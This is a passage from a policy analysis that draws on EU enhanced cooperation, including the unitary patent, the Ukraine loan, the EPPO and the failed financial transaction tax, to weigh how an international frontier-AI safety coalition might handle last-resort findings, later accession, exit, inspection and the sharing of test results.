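These figures depend on where the count starts. If Spain was right to start from the language proposal, the patent talks reached deadlock in little more than four months. The loan looks less abrupt if the count starts on 23 October 2025, when 26 states committed to meeting Ukraine's financial needs and asked the Commission for options. That makes 57 days, still a very short time for 27 governments to seek agreement.

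The Council justified enhanced cooperation on grounds of urgency. Ukraine was running out of money, and according to the Council of the EU's *Council Decision authorising enhanced cooperation* (2026), the International Monetary Fund could not begin a new lending programme until other lenders had given sufficient assurances. The member states' ambassadors considered this urgency when they concluded that the Union as a whole could not act in time.

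Urgency is a good reason to give governments less time to agree. They can spend ten years negotiating a patent and still produce something useful, but a rescue loan is of little use once the borrower has run out of money. Someone still has to show that governments will not agree in the time they have. The Council's reasoning about this for the loan is odd, since the 24 participants could have outvoted the other three. The Council could call this an impasse because it treated the loan and the budget change behind it as one package. Some governments would support the loan only with a guarantee from the EU budget, while others were reluctant to bear the cost.

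In that case, "last resort" meant the best arrangement governments could find before the money was due. That is a defensible reading of "within a reasonable period", but it is looser than the Court's 2013 test of whether agreement was possible in the foreseeable future. The three states outside the loan had obtained the exemption they wanted, so they had little reason to ask the Court which reading was correct.

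The looser reading is open to abuse if a group can set its own deadline, because any group in a hurry could then meet the condition by declaring one. Ukraine's deadline came from its finances, which the 24 did not control. A coalition that said AI rules could not wait beyond the spring would need to point to a similar constraint outside its control, such as the expected release of a model with a known dangerous ability.

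### Disagreement over whether to act and over how

The legal scholar Fabbrini (2013) concluded that the Court had decided the patent case wrongly. He considered the position of Spain and Italy unreasonable as policy but correct in law. Set out in steps, and with the facts of the case filled in, the argument is this:

1. The history and structure of the treaty rules show that enhanced cooperation is for multi-speed integration, in which some states move ahead sooner than others.
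2. States may therefore use it when they disagree about whether to act together at EU level, but not when they disagree about how.
3. Spain and Italy disagreed with the others about how to act, because they objected to the language rules.
4. The treaty gives every state a veto over exactly those rules.
5. The Council therefore used the procedure to get round a veto, which is a misuse of its powers.

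The argument depends almost entirely on its second step, which is not in Article 20. The article refers only to objectives that the Union cannot attain, without specifying why it cannot attain them. Fabbrini infers the limit from the purpose of the procedure, but the history also supports a broader purpose. According to Szwarc, the procedure shifted attention from the least enthusiastic governments to those willing to go further, and one hope was that the threat of exclusion would change hesitant governments' minds. That threat is at least as useful against a government that dislikes the details as against one that rejects the whole idea.

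The distinction would also be hard to apply. Hungary could present itself as opposing common parenthood rules or as supporting different ones. Under Fabbrini's rule, a government could keep its veto just by saying that it favoured the aim but disliked the text, so only governments that openly opposed the aim would lose it.

A veto also protects a state from rules it has not accepted. Spain kept that protection, because the unitary patent does not apply there, but it lost the power to stop 25 other states from making rules for themselves. Nothing in the treaty's unanimity requirement clearly gave Spain that power, and Article 333 is evidence against it.

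The Court therefore seems to have been right on the law, but Fabbrini's distinction points to a drawback. States that disagree only about how to act are usually closer to a compromise, and a majority that can go ahead without the others has less reason to look for one. Once 25 governments had asked to proceed, they had little reason to offer Spain or Italy anything on languages. Much of the disagreement over frontier AI is also about how to act. Few governments say that dangerous models should go untested, but they differ on who should test them and whether developers may refuse.

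### Who could declare that AI talks have failed

An AI coalition copying the last-resort condition would need a wider negotiation that could fail, and someone to declare that it had failed. One possible negotiation has been proposed. On 23 November 2026, at the end of a summit on AI safety in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on governments to begin talks on a worldwide framework for managing AI risks. He urged them to develop it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

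allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) lists what Guterres wants in the framework, including common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that could not apply the rules alone. Much of this matches what the 20 countries behind the September call on frontier models had already asked for. They could reasonably treat 23 November 2027 as the end of a "reasonable period", since a year leaves time for a serious attempt. But the date binds nobody. Guterres also leaves office at the end of December 2026, so a successor would have to hold governments to it.

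It is less clear who could certify that negotiations have failed. The day after the summit, Guterres told the Security Council that governments must use two new UN bodies to build cooperation, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, gives all countries the same evidence and could help judge urgency. In July it warned that safeguards were failing to keep pace with AI capabilities, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) reported. But scientists have no special insight into whether diplomats can still compromise.

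The other body is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where every country can speak. Its chairs could report on how far apart governments remain, though they would have little evidence at present. The first session lasted two days, and Guterres noted that 111 of the participating countries had never joined any discussion on AI before.

The UN General Assembly comes closest to the EU Council, because it decides by vote and no country has a veto. A resolution stating that talks had failed would have no legal effect on the United States or China, but it would make it harder for either to claim that the coalition had shut it out. The Security Council could not make this finding, since both countries can veto its decisions. The coalition could also make the finding itself, which would be quick but would persuade few people outside the group.

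Anyone who finds that the last-resort condition is met would have to address evidence that the largest powers still have something to agree on. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), argues that the major powers share worries about cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation and loss of control over autonomous systems. It also finds similar rules taking shape in different countries, such as computing thresholds of around 10^26 operations for the most powerful models, tests before release and prompt reporting of serious incidents. In May 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists.

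This is decent evidence that the two governments fear similar things, but weaker evidence that they would accept common obligations. The American order of June 2026 that the article cites sets up voluntary access to models before release and rejects mandatory licensing. The Court's standard depends on willingness to compromise and on proposals that everyone could adopt, so whether the last-resort condition is met would differ from rule to rule. Talks on keeping models from terrorists have clearly not failed, and a shared incident-reporting system may be possible. Mandatory testing looks much less likely, and nothing in the article suggests that either government would accept a cap on training. A coalition would therefore need a separate finding for each rule, just as an EU group has to ask for permission on a particular matter.

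### The WTO, where everyone must consent

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has no last-resort rule. Some of its members can negotiate an agreement among themselves on a matter that concerns many more states (a plurilateral agreement). But they can add it to the WTO's rulebook only by consensus of the whole membership, including members it would not bind. One objection is enough to block this, however long the others have tried to persuade the objector.

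The Investment Facilitation for Development Agreement has the support of 131 WTO members, 94 of them developing economies. At the WTO's ministerial conference in March 2026, South Africa and Türkiye withdrew their objections, leaving only India to block it. Karl Sauvant and Rajesh Aggarwal, who favour the agreement, stress in *Impasse at the WTO on investment facilitation* (St. Martin News Network) that it requires little. It would make investment rules more transparent and administrative procedures simpler, but does not cover market access, investment protection or lawsuits by investors against states.

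India's stated objection was more about precedent. It said the agreement risked eroding the WTO's founding principles, and that members should first agree on safeguards for all plurilateral agreements. On 16 September 2026 it circulated principles for such safeguards, but not the safeguards themselves. Experts disagree about whether India has really softened its position, according to Trade β Blog's *India proposes guardrails for plurilaterals* (2026). India submitted these principles to general talks on WTO reform, which aim for some outcome at the next ministerial conference, due in 2028. In late October, Trade β Blog's *WTO REFORM* (2026) saw little prospect of agreement. The 131 supporters may therefore have to wait until 2028 or later for permission to add rules that India would not have to follow.

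Supporters of a separate agreement on electronic commerce could not get it into the WTO's rulebook, so they went ahead with interim arrangements outside it. The WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, agreed to act as depositary, the official who keeps a treaty's documents. At a meeting in early October, the United States argued that she had no authority to do so, while the EU defended her, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026). An AI coalition that wanted the UN to keep its records or host its meetings could expect similar complaints.

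In the EU, 25 states went ahead despite the objections of two because a qualified majority could authorise them. The WTO requires consensus, so one member's objection was enough to stop 131 others. An AI coalition that adopted a last-resort condition would need a way to decide, without consensus, that talks had failed. Otherwise, the United States could block the finding by insisting that the talks were going well.

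### Should an AI coalition have to wait?

Guterres has given a reason to try wider talks first. In September he warned that voluntary pauses would not solve the problem if they were isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). A group that caps training too early may use up its political support on a rule that outsiders can defeat, when longer negotiations might have persuaded some of them to join.

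Wider talks would also give a voice to countries that have no frontier developers but are affected by their models. At the Barbados summit, the country's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said small states often have no chance to share their views on rules that affect them. A coalition of rich states that skipped the UN would confirm her complaint and miss objections that could improve the rules.

One argument against waiting is that an AI coalition would build its own institutions, so it would owe outsiders less than an EU group does. A government that wanted delay could also exploit the requirement by hinting at concessions whenever the others were about to give up. The Court's test is vulnerable to this because it depends on willingness to compromise, which is easy to fake for a year. Meanwhile, developers would keep releasing models that no independent body had tested.

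A sensible compromise would be to require a last-resort finding only for rules that burden outsiders. States that want to exchange incident reports or test models together should start without one, since this takes nothing from anyone else and others can join if it works. But the coalition may also plan an access condition, which is a rule that outsiders must meet to sell in its market or to buy its chips, computing or models. Such a rule puts pressure on governments and companies that had no vote on it, and a documented attempt at a wider deal would make it easier to defend.

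For those rules, a fixed date would work better than a certifier. The coalition could announce that it will act after 23 November 2027 unless governments have agreed on a worldwide text that covers the same point. Nobody would then have to declare that the talks had failed, and a holdout would gain nothing by prolonging them. But coalition members could wait out the year without negotiating seriously. To show that they had tried, they could publish each offer and reply, much as the Council had to account for ten years of language schemes. They could also draft their own rules in the meantime, as Ireland did with the parenthood text, so that they would not need another year of drafting if the deadline was missed.

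## Openness to states that join later

EU law gives every member state the right to join an enhanced cooperation later, and on most subjects no participant can veto a newcomer that meets the conditions. A frontier AI coalition might want to be equally open, since its rules would achieve more if they covered more developers. But it would also have to consider that some applicants might want to join in order to weaken the rules or learn its test results.

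### How a member state joins

Under Article 328 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union*, a latecomer must meet any conditions in the authorising decision and accept the acts already adopted. Article 331 sets out the procedure:

1. The state notifies the Council and the Commission that it wants to take part. It needs no invitation.
2. If the state meets the conditions, the Commission confirms its participation within four months. The Commission also adopts any transitional measures, such as a later starting date.
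3. If the state falls short, the Commission must tell it what to do and set a deadline for looking at the request again.
4. If the Commission still finds that the state falls short, the state can take its request to the Council, where only the participants vote.

The participants vote on an applicant only after the Commission has turned it down twice. This protects applicants, because a participant may have selfish reasons to keep a competitor out. But in foreign policy, the Council decides from the start, and the participants must agree unanimously that the applicant meets the conditions, so any one of them can hold up the application.

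Past cases give little idea of what the conditions might be, though Böttner suggests economic indicators as one possibility. He concludes from the drafting history that conditions must be objective and that every member state must be able to meet them, so a group cannot use them to shut out a particular government. The conditions also belong in the authorising decision, on which all 27 states vote, so the founders cannot add new ones later to keep out an unwelcome applicant.

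### Four meanings of "open"

An agreement can be open at the start, so any state that is ready when the others are may become a founder. Thirteen states joined the first twelve behind the unitary patent in this way.

An agreement can also let newcomers join later with the same rights and duties as the founders. Enhanced cooperation is open in both ways. The same terms can still be a greater burden for a latecomer, because the founders chose rules that suited them.

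Founders may instead offer outsiders some of the benefits without full membership. For example, non-EU countries can take part in the Ukraine loan's defence purchases. According to European Pravda's *EU ambassadors agree on €90bn loan for Ukraine* (2026), a country that qualifies through a security and defence partnership must give Ukraine significant financial and military support and share the borrowing costs.

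Finally, an agreement can be open by invitation, so that existing members choose whom to admit. The Council of Europe's AI convention works this way for states outside the Council that did not help to draft it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty to stop work towards AI far beyond human ability, uses invitation for its governing body, the Executive Council. The United States and China would be the first members, and other states with significant power or leverage over AI development could join later.

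### Who has joined later

States including Estonia and Greece have used the right to join an enhanced cooperation late nine times, counting each state once for every group it entered. The years given for late joiners are those in which the Commission confirmed their participation.

| Enhanced cooperation | Participants at the start | Late arrivals | Participants now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divorce law | 14 (2010) | Lithuania (2012), Greece (2014), Estonia (2016) | 17 |
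| Unitary patent | 25 (2011) | Italy (2015) | 25, since Britain left the EU |
| European Public Prosecutor's Office | 20 (2017) | Netherlands and Malta (2018), Poland and Sweden (2024), Hungary (2026) | 25 |
| Loan to Ukraine | 24 (2026) | None | 24 |

Greece was among the first states to ask for the divorce rules, but it withdrew its request in March 2010, before the Council authorised the group. It joined almost four years later. The Commission gave each of the three states that joined late about 18 months before the rules applied to it.

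Italy sued to stop the unitary patent because of its language rules, lost in 2013, and joined in 2015 with those rules unchanged. Böttner notes that other states have also joined arrangements they had strongly resisted, and takes this as a sign that disputed rules are not a severe obstacle to joining. But Spain, which objected to the same rules as Italy, has still not joined.

Hungary's entry into the European Public Prosecutor's Office (EPPO) shows how quickly the procedure can work. Viktor Orbán's government had refused to join for years. His successor, Péter Magyar, applied on 28 May 2026 and had the Commission's approval on 10 July, about six weeks later, according to Népszava's *Jóváhagyták Magyarország csatlakozási kérelmét az Európai Ügyészséghez* (2026). Only Denmark and Ireland, which have treaty opt-outs from EU justice policy, remain outside. *Hungary Joins EPPO* (Wahl, 2026) explains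 that the EPPO regulation therefore stopped being an act of enhanced cooperation on 2 August and became ordinary EU law. Any new member state will have to accept it.

The group had grown from 20 states to include every member of the Union except the two with opt-outs. This took almost nine years, and Poland and Hungary joined only after elections had changed their governments. The right to join had not persuaded Orbán to take part, but it let Magyar bring Hungary in without negotiating with 24 other governments.

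When a state joins late, the rules can still apply to a period before it joined. The EPPO will not start work in Hungary until 20 days after the Council appoints a Hungarian prosecutor, but its jurisdiction there will reach back to 1 June 2021, according to Xinhua's *Hungary approved to join European Public Prosecutor's Office* (2026). It could therefore prosecute people who defrauded the EU budget while Hungary was outside.

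A state that joins the Ukraine loan later also guarantees the money lent before it joined, but the Council of the EU makes it pay interest and other running costs only from the day it joins. For example, if a state with a 2% share joins after the EU has lent €50 billion, it pays none of the earlier interest. But it owes €1 billion if Ukraine repays nothing and the EU calls on the guarantee for the full amount.

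An AI coalition could do something similar by requiring developers in a new member state to submit the models they have already released as well as future ones. Otherwise a developer could rush to release a dangerous model just before its government joined.

### Rules that others wrote

States that join later get rules they had no part in writing. Founders can favour their own industries and leave other states to accept the result or stay out. The Court of Justice left them free to do so when it held, in the patent case, that participants may adopt rules the non-participants would have rejected, including those that caused the deadlock. Böttner calls this a "late-mover disadvantage" and warns that it could permanently separate participants from non-participants.

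Non-participants can still argue their case in the Council. This gives them some influence over details that nobody has fought over yet, but much less over the main dispute, because the participants no longer need their votes.

The reply is even weaker for AI. Böttner observes that in the EU cases he studied, the governments that stayed out were able to take part but unwilling, so they gave up their vote by choice. Many countries would stay out of an AI coalition because they have no testing institute and few officials who could follow the talks. A seat at the meetings would do little for them. The coalition could pay for their delegates to attend, and it could schedule a review of the rules after a few years in which states that had joined since would have the same vote as the founders.

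### Leaving

A state can leave the EU altogether, but Articles 326 to 334 contain no procedure for leaving a single enhanced cooperation, and nothing else in the treaties lets a participant do so by giving notice.

In January 2013 the Council authorised Estonia and ten other states to use enhanced cooperation to create a financial transaction tax, a small charge on trades in shares and other financial products. Estonia withdrew in March 2016, before the group had adopted a law. It had no tax to repeal and owed the others nothing, so its exit is weak evidence of whether a state could leave once an implementing act bound it. A state probably could not do so alone, because the act would be EU law and the EU's legislators would have to change it. Ten states remained after Estonia left. If two more had withdrawn, the group would have fallen below the minimum of nine, and the treaties do not say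 whether it could have continued.

Participants can more easily refuse to go further. Bulgaria took part in the first Ukraine loan, but EUalive's *EU tables €45bn Ukraine loan* (2026) listed it on 19 November with Czechia, Hungary and Slovakia as unwilling to join the next one. A week later Bulgaria agreed to contribute, though not to weapons and ammunition, according to Euronews' *After initial reluctance, Bulgaria will join €45 billion Ukraine loan* (2026).

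An AI treaty would need clearer exit terms. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) treats START, the 1991 treaty limiting US and Soviet nuclear forces, as perhaps the closest precedent. Its successor, New START, signed in 2010, required three months' notice of withdrawal. That would be short for AI. Developers take months to train a frontier model, so a government could leave and let a forbidden training run begin before the others had agreed on a response. Longer notice would help, but a government could still stop complying without giving notice. Russia suspended its participation in New START before the treaty expired, alleging that the United States had broken it. An AI treaty should also require departing states to keep other members' test results secret.

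### A state that joins to weaken the rules

A government might dislike a coalition's testing rules because they slow down its main developer. It could join, accept every existing rule and then vote against each update.

Under the EU procedure, a state that joins later could not repeal the earlier acts by itself, but it could immediately veto new ones where the participants need unanimity. Under qualified majority voting, even a very populous newcomer would need at least one ally to block an act, because the treaty does not let a single state form a blocking minority. The founders can prepare for a newcomer's veto by using Article 333 to switch from unanimity to qualified majority voting before it joins. The newcomer would presumably have to accept the switch along with everything else they had adopted.

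Blocked updates would damage AI rules more than patent rules because many AI rules depend on a computing threshold. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes computing as a proxy for dangerous abilities, which are hard to know before training. If developers learn to produce the same abilities with a tenth of the computing, a threshold of 10^26 operations will miss models as dangerous as those it once caught. A state that vetoes a lower threshold can then make the rule useless.

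Entry conditions are a poor defence here, because no objective test can show how a government intends to use its vote. The coalition would do better to decide technical updates by majority from the start, and to suspend the vote of any member that fails to apply the existing rules. Newcomers could also go without a vote for their first year, but they would then join on worse terms than the founders, which would make it harder to answer the complaint that they must follow rules written by others.

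### A state that refuses inspection

In a harder case, a state with a leading developer asks to join. It accepts testing and incident reporting but will not let foreign inspectors into its data centres. The other members would be tempted to admit it on those terms, since its developer might matter more than all of theirs together.

A refusal to accept inspection may be sincere. Belfield writes that Soviet objections to on-site inspection obstructed arms control during the Cold War, and that the agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites and other intelligence instead. In the 1990s American drug companies lobbied against a system for verifying the ban on biological weapons because they feared for their trade secrets. AI developers have trade secrets too, and some of their computing may serve the military.

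Admitting a state that refuses physical inspection could undo the agreement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that states may be unwilling to limit their own AI development if they cannot trust others to do the same. If the strongest member is exempt from inspection, the others have a reason to stop complying. Remote monitoring may eventually solve this problem, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) found that many of the ideal technical solutions were not yet feasible. It also found that physical inspection could often replace them, so a state that refuses it may be rejecting the best method available.

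The coalition could ask for less, as Belfield does in proposing to inspect only the largest computing clusters, and perhaps only to check randomly chosen chips for tampering with their remote monitoring. The inspectors would not need to see what the chips had computed. If the state refused even this, the coalition should deny it full membership. That would be compatible with openness as Böttner describes it, as long as the founders accepted the same inspections and any other state could too. The state could still exchange incident reports, which are useful without inspection.

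Someone also has to judge whether an applicant meets the conditions. In the EU the Commission does this, and it must meet a deadline and explain what is missing. Belfield's plan for a "Secure Chips Agreement" has no such safeguard. States that did not comply with an international agency's safety rules could not import the most advanced AI chips, and if they later complied, the participating states could reassess them. Belfield concedes that critics may find this unfair, as they do the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows some states to have nuclear weapons and forbids others. The agreement would be easier to defend against that charge if an independent secretariat had to decide on each application within, say, four months. But the founders would have to give up some control, and the governments that supply the chips might not agree to that.

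### Who may see evaluation results

Laws on divorce or patents are public, so a new participant learns nothing secret by joining. But reports on tests of frontier models can contain dangerous information. A report that a model can help someone make a biological weapon may include the prompts that elicited the help, and a report on a model's safeguards may show how to get around them. Letting every member read everything would let a hostile government get this information by joining, but members who share nothing have to trust each other's claims.

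A coalition could tell all its members which dangerous abilities the testers found and whether the developer has dealt with them, while leaving the prompts and transcripts with the testers and the developer. Belfield suggests something similar even for adversaries, who would receive redacted risk assessments and test results that reassure them without conceding any advantage. However, a redacted report is only partly reassuring, because its readers cannot tell whether the redactions hide the worst findings, so they need someone they trust to have read the whole report.

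The EPPO's way of admitting Hungary may help with this. Hungary nominates three candidates for European prosecutor, and the Council appoints one after hearing an independent panel. This gives Hungary a prosecutor inside the office without giving its government the case files. A joint AI testing body could recruit in the same way, giving each member state an expert on the staff whom the other members had vetted.

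A coalition can let in any state that accepts its rules, but giving every member the most dangerous details would be reckless, because vetting sometimes fails. Belfield mentions Klaus Fuchs, a British citizen who spied for the Soviet Union while working on the American atomic bomb project.

### Starting among allies

Belfield's paper, dated September 2024 and posted online in July 2025, also proposes a partnership that would expand in stages. The United States, its allies and leading companies would train frontier models together. The partnership's purpose is to build AI under common safety and security standards, so it is not quite a coalition for making rules, but such a coalition could admit members in the same order.

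The partners would first agree on funding, a location and an advance order for the next generation of chips. They would then build a computing cluster and train one frontier model as a pilot, testing it before, during and after training. If that went well, they would invest in larger clusters, making a new decision every one to two years. In the fourth phase, they would bring in the remaining private and national projects by giving the partnership priority access to the best chips, or even sole access. Belfield adds that membership of the Secure Chips Agreement might be a condition for joining the partnership. Böttner thinks EU law would similarly allow participation in one enhanced cooperation to be a condition for joining another.

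Adversaries would come last and would never become members. Belfield considers the risk of espionage too high to admit China. The partnership would instead offer adversaries agreements like those in arms control, with shared information and possibly inspections, to show that it was not hiding a training run.

Allies who already share intelligence have a good basis for sharing a computing cluster, and the partners could stop after a failed pilot without having spent the full budget. But members would have less say than they do in the EU, because Belfield expects the United States to make the main decisions, while allies are informed or consulted and can leave if they object. The plan also needs the United States to lead, and the governments now calling for binding AI rules do not have its support. Belfield discusses an allied project without the United States, but calls this very much a second-best,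 partly because the East Asian allies depend on American protection.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* reverses the order by starting with the United States and China, on the grounds that any AI agreement needs both. This seems right for a cap on training, which outsiders can easily defeat, but shared testing is easier to start among allies and still useful. Either way, outside states would depend on the founders' goodwill. A coalition that expanded in stages could reduce that dependence by publishing the conditions for every stage on its first day and promising to admit any state that met them.

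## Why some groups grow and others stall

A right to join later is of little use to a state that is better off outside the group. In March 2011 the Council authorised 25 member states to create the unitary patent. They adopted the law in December 2012, and Italy, which had sued to stop them, later joined. In January 2013 the Council authorised 11 member states to create a financial transaction tax. Estonia has since left, and the others have still not adopted a law, almost 14 years after the authorisation.

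One reason some groups grow and others stall is who gets the benefit. Philippart credits the unitary patent with giving companies much faster, wider and cheaper protection in the participating countries. The patent does not apply in states that stay out, so a Spanish company can apply for one but cannot use it to stop a competitor from copying its invention in Spain. Even so, the patent was slow to arrive because it needed a new court, and the separate treaty setting up that court took ten years to ratify. Gerards and Wessels (2019), in *Enhancing ‘Enhanced Cooperation’*, note that Poland took part in the enhanced cooperation but did not sign the treaty on the court.

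If participating states tax transactions in their own financial centres, states that stay out can gain business, because banks can move their trades there.

### Eleven states and a tax

The Commission proposed the tax for the whole Union in September 2011, when governments wanted banks to help pay for the financial crisis. After that proposal failed, it drafted an almost identical one for the 11 member states in February 2013. Baert's *Financial transaction tax (FTT)* gives the minimum rates as 0.1% for most financial instruments and 0.01% for derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on another asset. The tax on a €1 million sale of shares would have been at least €1,000.

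EU tax law requires unanimity, so enhanced cooperation reduced the number of vetoes from 27 to 11. Under Article 333, the group could have given up those 11 vetoes, but only by a unanimous vote. By April 2013 the participants no longer agreed on even basic points, according to International Tax Review's *EU*, and a leaked document showed that some had grave concerns about the effects of the tax. Britain, which was outside the group, challenged the authorisation in court and lost.

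Some concerns were about what outsiders would do. Cédelle (2015), in a working paper for Oxford University's Centre for Business Taxation, saw a risk of double taxation where a non-participant had its own transaction tax. After the Brexit vote, several governments hoped to attract banks from London. Ministers worried in September 2017 that the EU tax would make this harder, according to press reports cited in Tax Journal's *EU's financial transaction tax* (2018).

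France and Germany tried to rescue the plan in 2018 with a narrower tax, modelled on France's existing one. The Council of the EU's *Council Directive implementing enhanced cooperation in the area of financial transaction tax* (2019), a German progress report, describes a rate of at least 0.2% on purchases of shares in companies with a head office in the EU and a market value above €1 billion. Such a tax applies wherever the shares are traded, so a bank cannot avoid it by trading them in London. But most of the revenue would presumably have gone to countries with many large companies. In March 2019 the finance ministers agreed to compensate one another but did not settle how.

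In January 2020 Austria's finance minister, Gernot Blümel, threatened to withdraw Austria from the ten states negotiating a financial transaction tax (FTT) unless he saw a new proposal, according to Agence Europe's *Without a new proposal on FTT, Austria threatens to withdraw*. That would have left nine states, the minimum for enhanced cooperation. In 2021 Portugal, then chairing the Council, reopened the discussion among all 27 member states. Fontana, in *No significant breakthrough on FTT in EU Council working group*, reported that the 27 states' positions had hardly changed, and the ten participants went back to the French-style text.

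The Commission announced in October 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal within six months, according to the Council of the EU's *ECOFIN report on tax issues* (2025). Members of the European Parliament objected in February 2026, Agence Europe reported in *MEPs express frustration at European Commission’s withdrawal of five proposals*. By July their resistance had faded, and Parliament's resolution *A coherent tax framework for the EU’s financial sector* (2026) acknowledged the lack of progress and merely took note of the planned withdrawal. The withdrawal leaves the states authorised to cooperate in 2013 with no text to adopt.

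According to the same resolution, at least seven member states levy their own transaction taxes, without coordinating the scope or the rates. Some governments were therefore willing to adopt a tax alone. Participants were cautious about a common tax because they feared losing business to outsiders, and the unanimity requirement allowed any one of them to block it.

### Club goods and public goods

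Philippart argues more generally that enhanced cooperation attracts states when it produces club goods, which are benefits that a group can keep from those who have not joined. His example is EU Inc., a proposed optional form of company under EU law, which would make the participating states more attractive to innovators. When a group instead produces a public good, which reaches everyone whether or not they helped to provide it, outsiders' only reasons to join are to avoid being called free riders and to avoid isolation on other issues.

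States may also join because the group's success harms them. Philippart expects cross-border VAT fraudsters to move to countries where the EU prosecutor's office, the EPPO, has no powers. The transaction tax would also have moved activity to outsiders, but that activity was bank trading, which governments want. AI rules could have either effect. Strict testing might send a developer's investment to a state outside the coalition, which would welcome it. It might also lead sellers of unsafe models to concentrate on that state's customers, which would give the state a reason to join.

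Research on past cases supports Philippart's distinction, although there are few cases. Kroll and Leuffen (2015), in *Enhanced Cooperation in Practice*, compared nine cases and found that the use of the procedure depends largely on externalities, meaning a policy's effects on those outside the group. Gerards and Wessels observe that governments began with divorce law and property rules for couples, which have little or no effect on outsiders. They considered the EPPO a bolder step, because outsiders could free-ride on it. Philippart uses the EPPO as an example of attraction. Both views are plausible, since a state outside the EPPO benefits when others protect the EU budget but may also receive the fraudsters they drive out.

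Domestic politics can matter more than either effect. *To join or not to join* (Ugarte Díez, 2022) found that better governance standards or a Eurosceptic party in government explained why states stayed out of the EPPO, and concluded that no single cause was enough. Poland and Hungary fit this account, because the EPPO offered them much the same benefits before and after the elections that led them to join.

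The Ukraine loan does not fit neatly with Philippart's distinction. Slovakia shares in whatever Europe gains from Ukraine's survival, yet 24 other states adopted the loan in little more than two months. Enough governments valued the result more than their share of the cost, but none of the three outsiders has joined. This suggests that his distinction better predicts whether a group will grow than whether it will form, although he makes an exception for defence and security, where he thinks political need should decide.

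### The threat of going ahead

Sometimes the prospect of a smaller group changes the holdouts' minds, so the other states do not need to form one. Philippart calls this the "shadow of enhanced cooperation".

The clearest case is the European arrest warrant, which lets a court in one member state have a suspect arrested and handed over by another. The Commission proposed it in September 2001, and every government had to agree. For a list of offences, the plan dropped the check that the act was also a crime in the country handing over the suspect. Italy wanted a shorter list. The Commission and Parliament argued for going ahead without Italy if necessary. Italy eventually gave way, which Böttner attributes to outside pressure and to the damage to its government's reputation at home. The Council adopted the warrant in June 2002.

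This threat was legally weaker than it looked. Under the Amsterdam rules, which still applied, Italy could have tried to veto the smaller group's authorisation too. But it would then have blocked both the warrant and the other states' attempt to adopt it without Italy, only months after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

The effect of threatening enhanced cooperation is harder to establish for energy taxation. The Commission proposed common rules in 1997, and after four years without agreement it publicly considered enhanced cooperation. Governments were still divided at the end of 2001. EU leaders discussed the matter in March 2002, and the Council adopted the directive in October 2003. Because about two years passed between the threat and the directive, the leaders' involvement may have mattered more. But the threat became more credible in February 2003, when the Treaty of Nice took effect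 and removed the national veto over authorising enhanced cooperation.

A threat to go ahead without the holdouts fails when nobody expects the willing states to carry it out. In 2005 the Commission proposed changes to car taxes to reduce carbon dioxide emissions. A member of the European Parliament suggested enhanced cooperation, but the plan failed. Böttner thinks it likely that the willing states did not want to carry a burden that others would escape. Lower emissions are a public good, so the holdouts would have benefited from them too.

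Governments can also choose to give up the threat of going ahead without the others. In 2014 the Council rejected enhanced cooperation for an equal-treatment directive, partly because it wanted basic rights to be protected consistently across the Union. Talks on the directive began in 2008 and were still going on when Böttner wrote in 2022. Even energy taxation is stuck again. The Commission proposed a revision in July 2021, and ministers still disagreed in November 2025, according to the Council of the EU.

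### Why a group of four may not become five

The economist Scott Barrett formalized the free-rider problem in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). He starts from the fact that no third party can enforce an environmental treaty, so the treaty must be self-enforcing, meaning that its members want to stay in it without being compelled. This is difficult because, as Barrett points out, a country does best when the others cooperate and it does not.

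An example with ten equal states, each considering the same safety rule, shows the problem. A state that adopts the rule loses 10 units and gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 3 units.

| States acting | Gain for each state outside | Gain for each acting state | Gain for each acting state with a members-only benefit of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | -7 | 1 |
| 3 | 9 | -1 | 7 |
| 4 | 12 | 2 | 10 |
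| 5 | 15 | 5 | 13 |
| 10 | no state outside | 20 | 28 |

Without the members-only benefit, three acting states each lose 1, so a group of fewer than four has no reason to act. Four acting states gain 2 each. All four stay because if one left, the other three would lose by continuing and would stop, and the state that left would get nothing. A fifth state would get 5 by joining, but it already gets 12 by staying out. The group therefore stops growing at four, although every state would gain 20 if all ten acted.

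The four acting states and the six outsiders together gain 80, or 40% of the 200 that full cooperation would produce. With 100 such states, the group would still stop at four, and the total gain would be 4% of what was possible. Barrett likewise concludes that agreements can do little when many countries share the resource. He reaches the same result in a second model, where states deal with each other repeatedly and can punish a free rider by withholding their own efforts. The threat works only if the others would carry it out, but they might do better to forgive the free rider and start cooperating again.

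The table also shows why a threat to go ahead may not worry the other states. If four states went ahead, the other six would each receive 12 at no cost.

A club good, which is a benefit that members can keep from outsiders, changes the decision. Suppose it is worth 8 to each member. A state that joins still gives up 10, but it gets back 3 from its own action and 8 from the club. It gains 1 however many others have joined, so all ten join. Any club good worth more than 7 would have this effect, because a state would otherwise lose 7 by joining.

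A smaller club benefit can backfire. If it is worth 6, two states are enough to gain by acting together, but a third does better by staying out. The group then stops at two instead of four, and the ten states gain less in total than they would without the club. Real governments are less calculating than this, and some would stay in a larger group out of conviction. But offering members a few modest privileges may not help a coalition grow.

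### When one state supplies half the benefit

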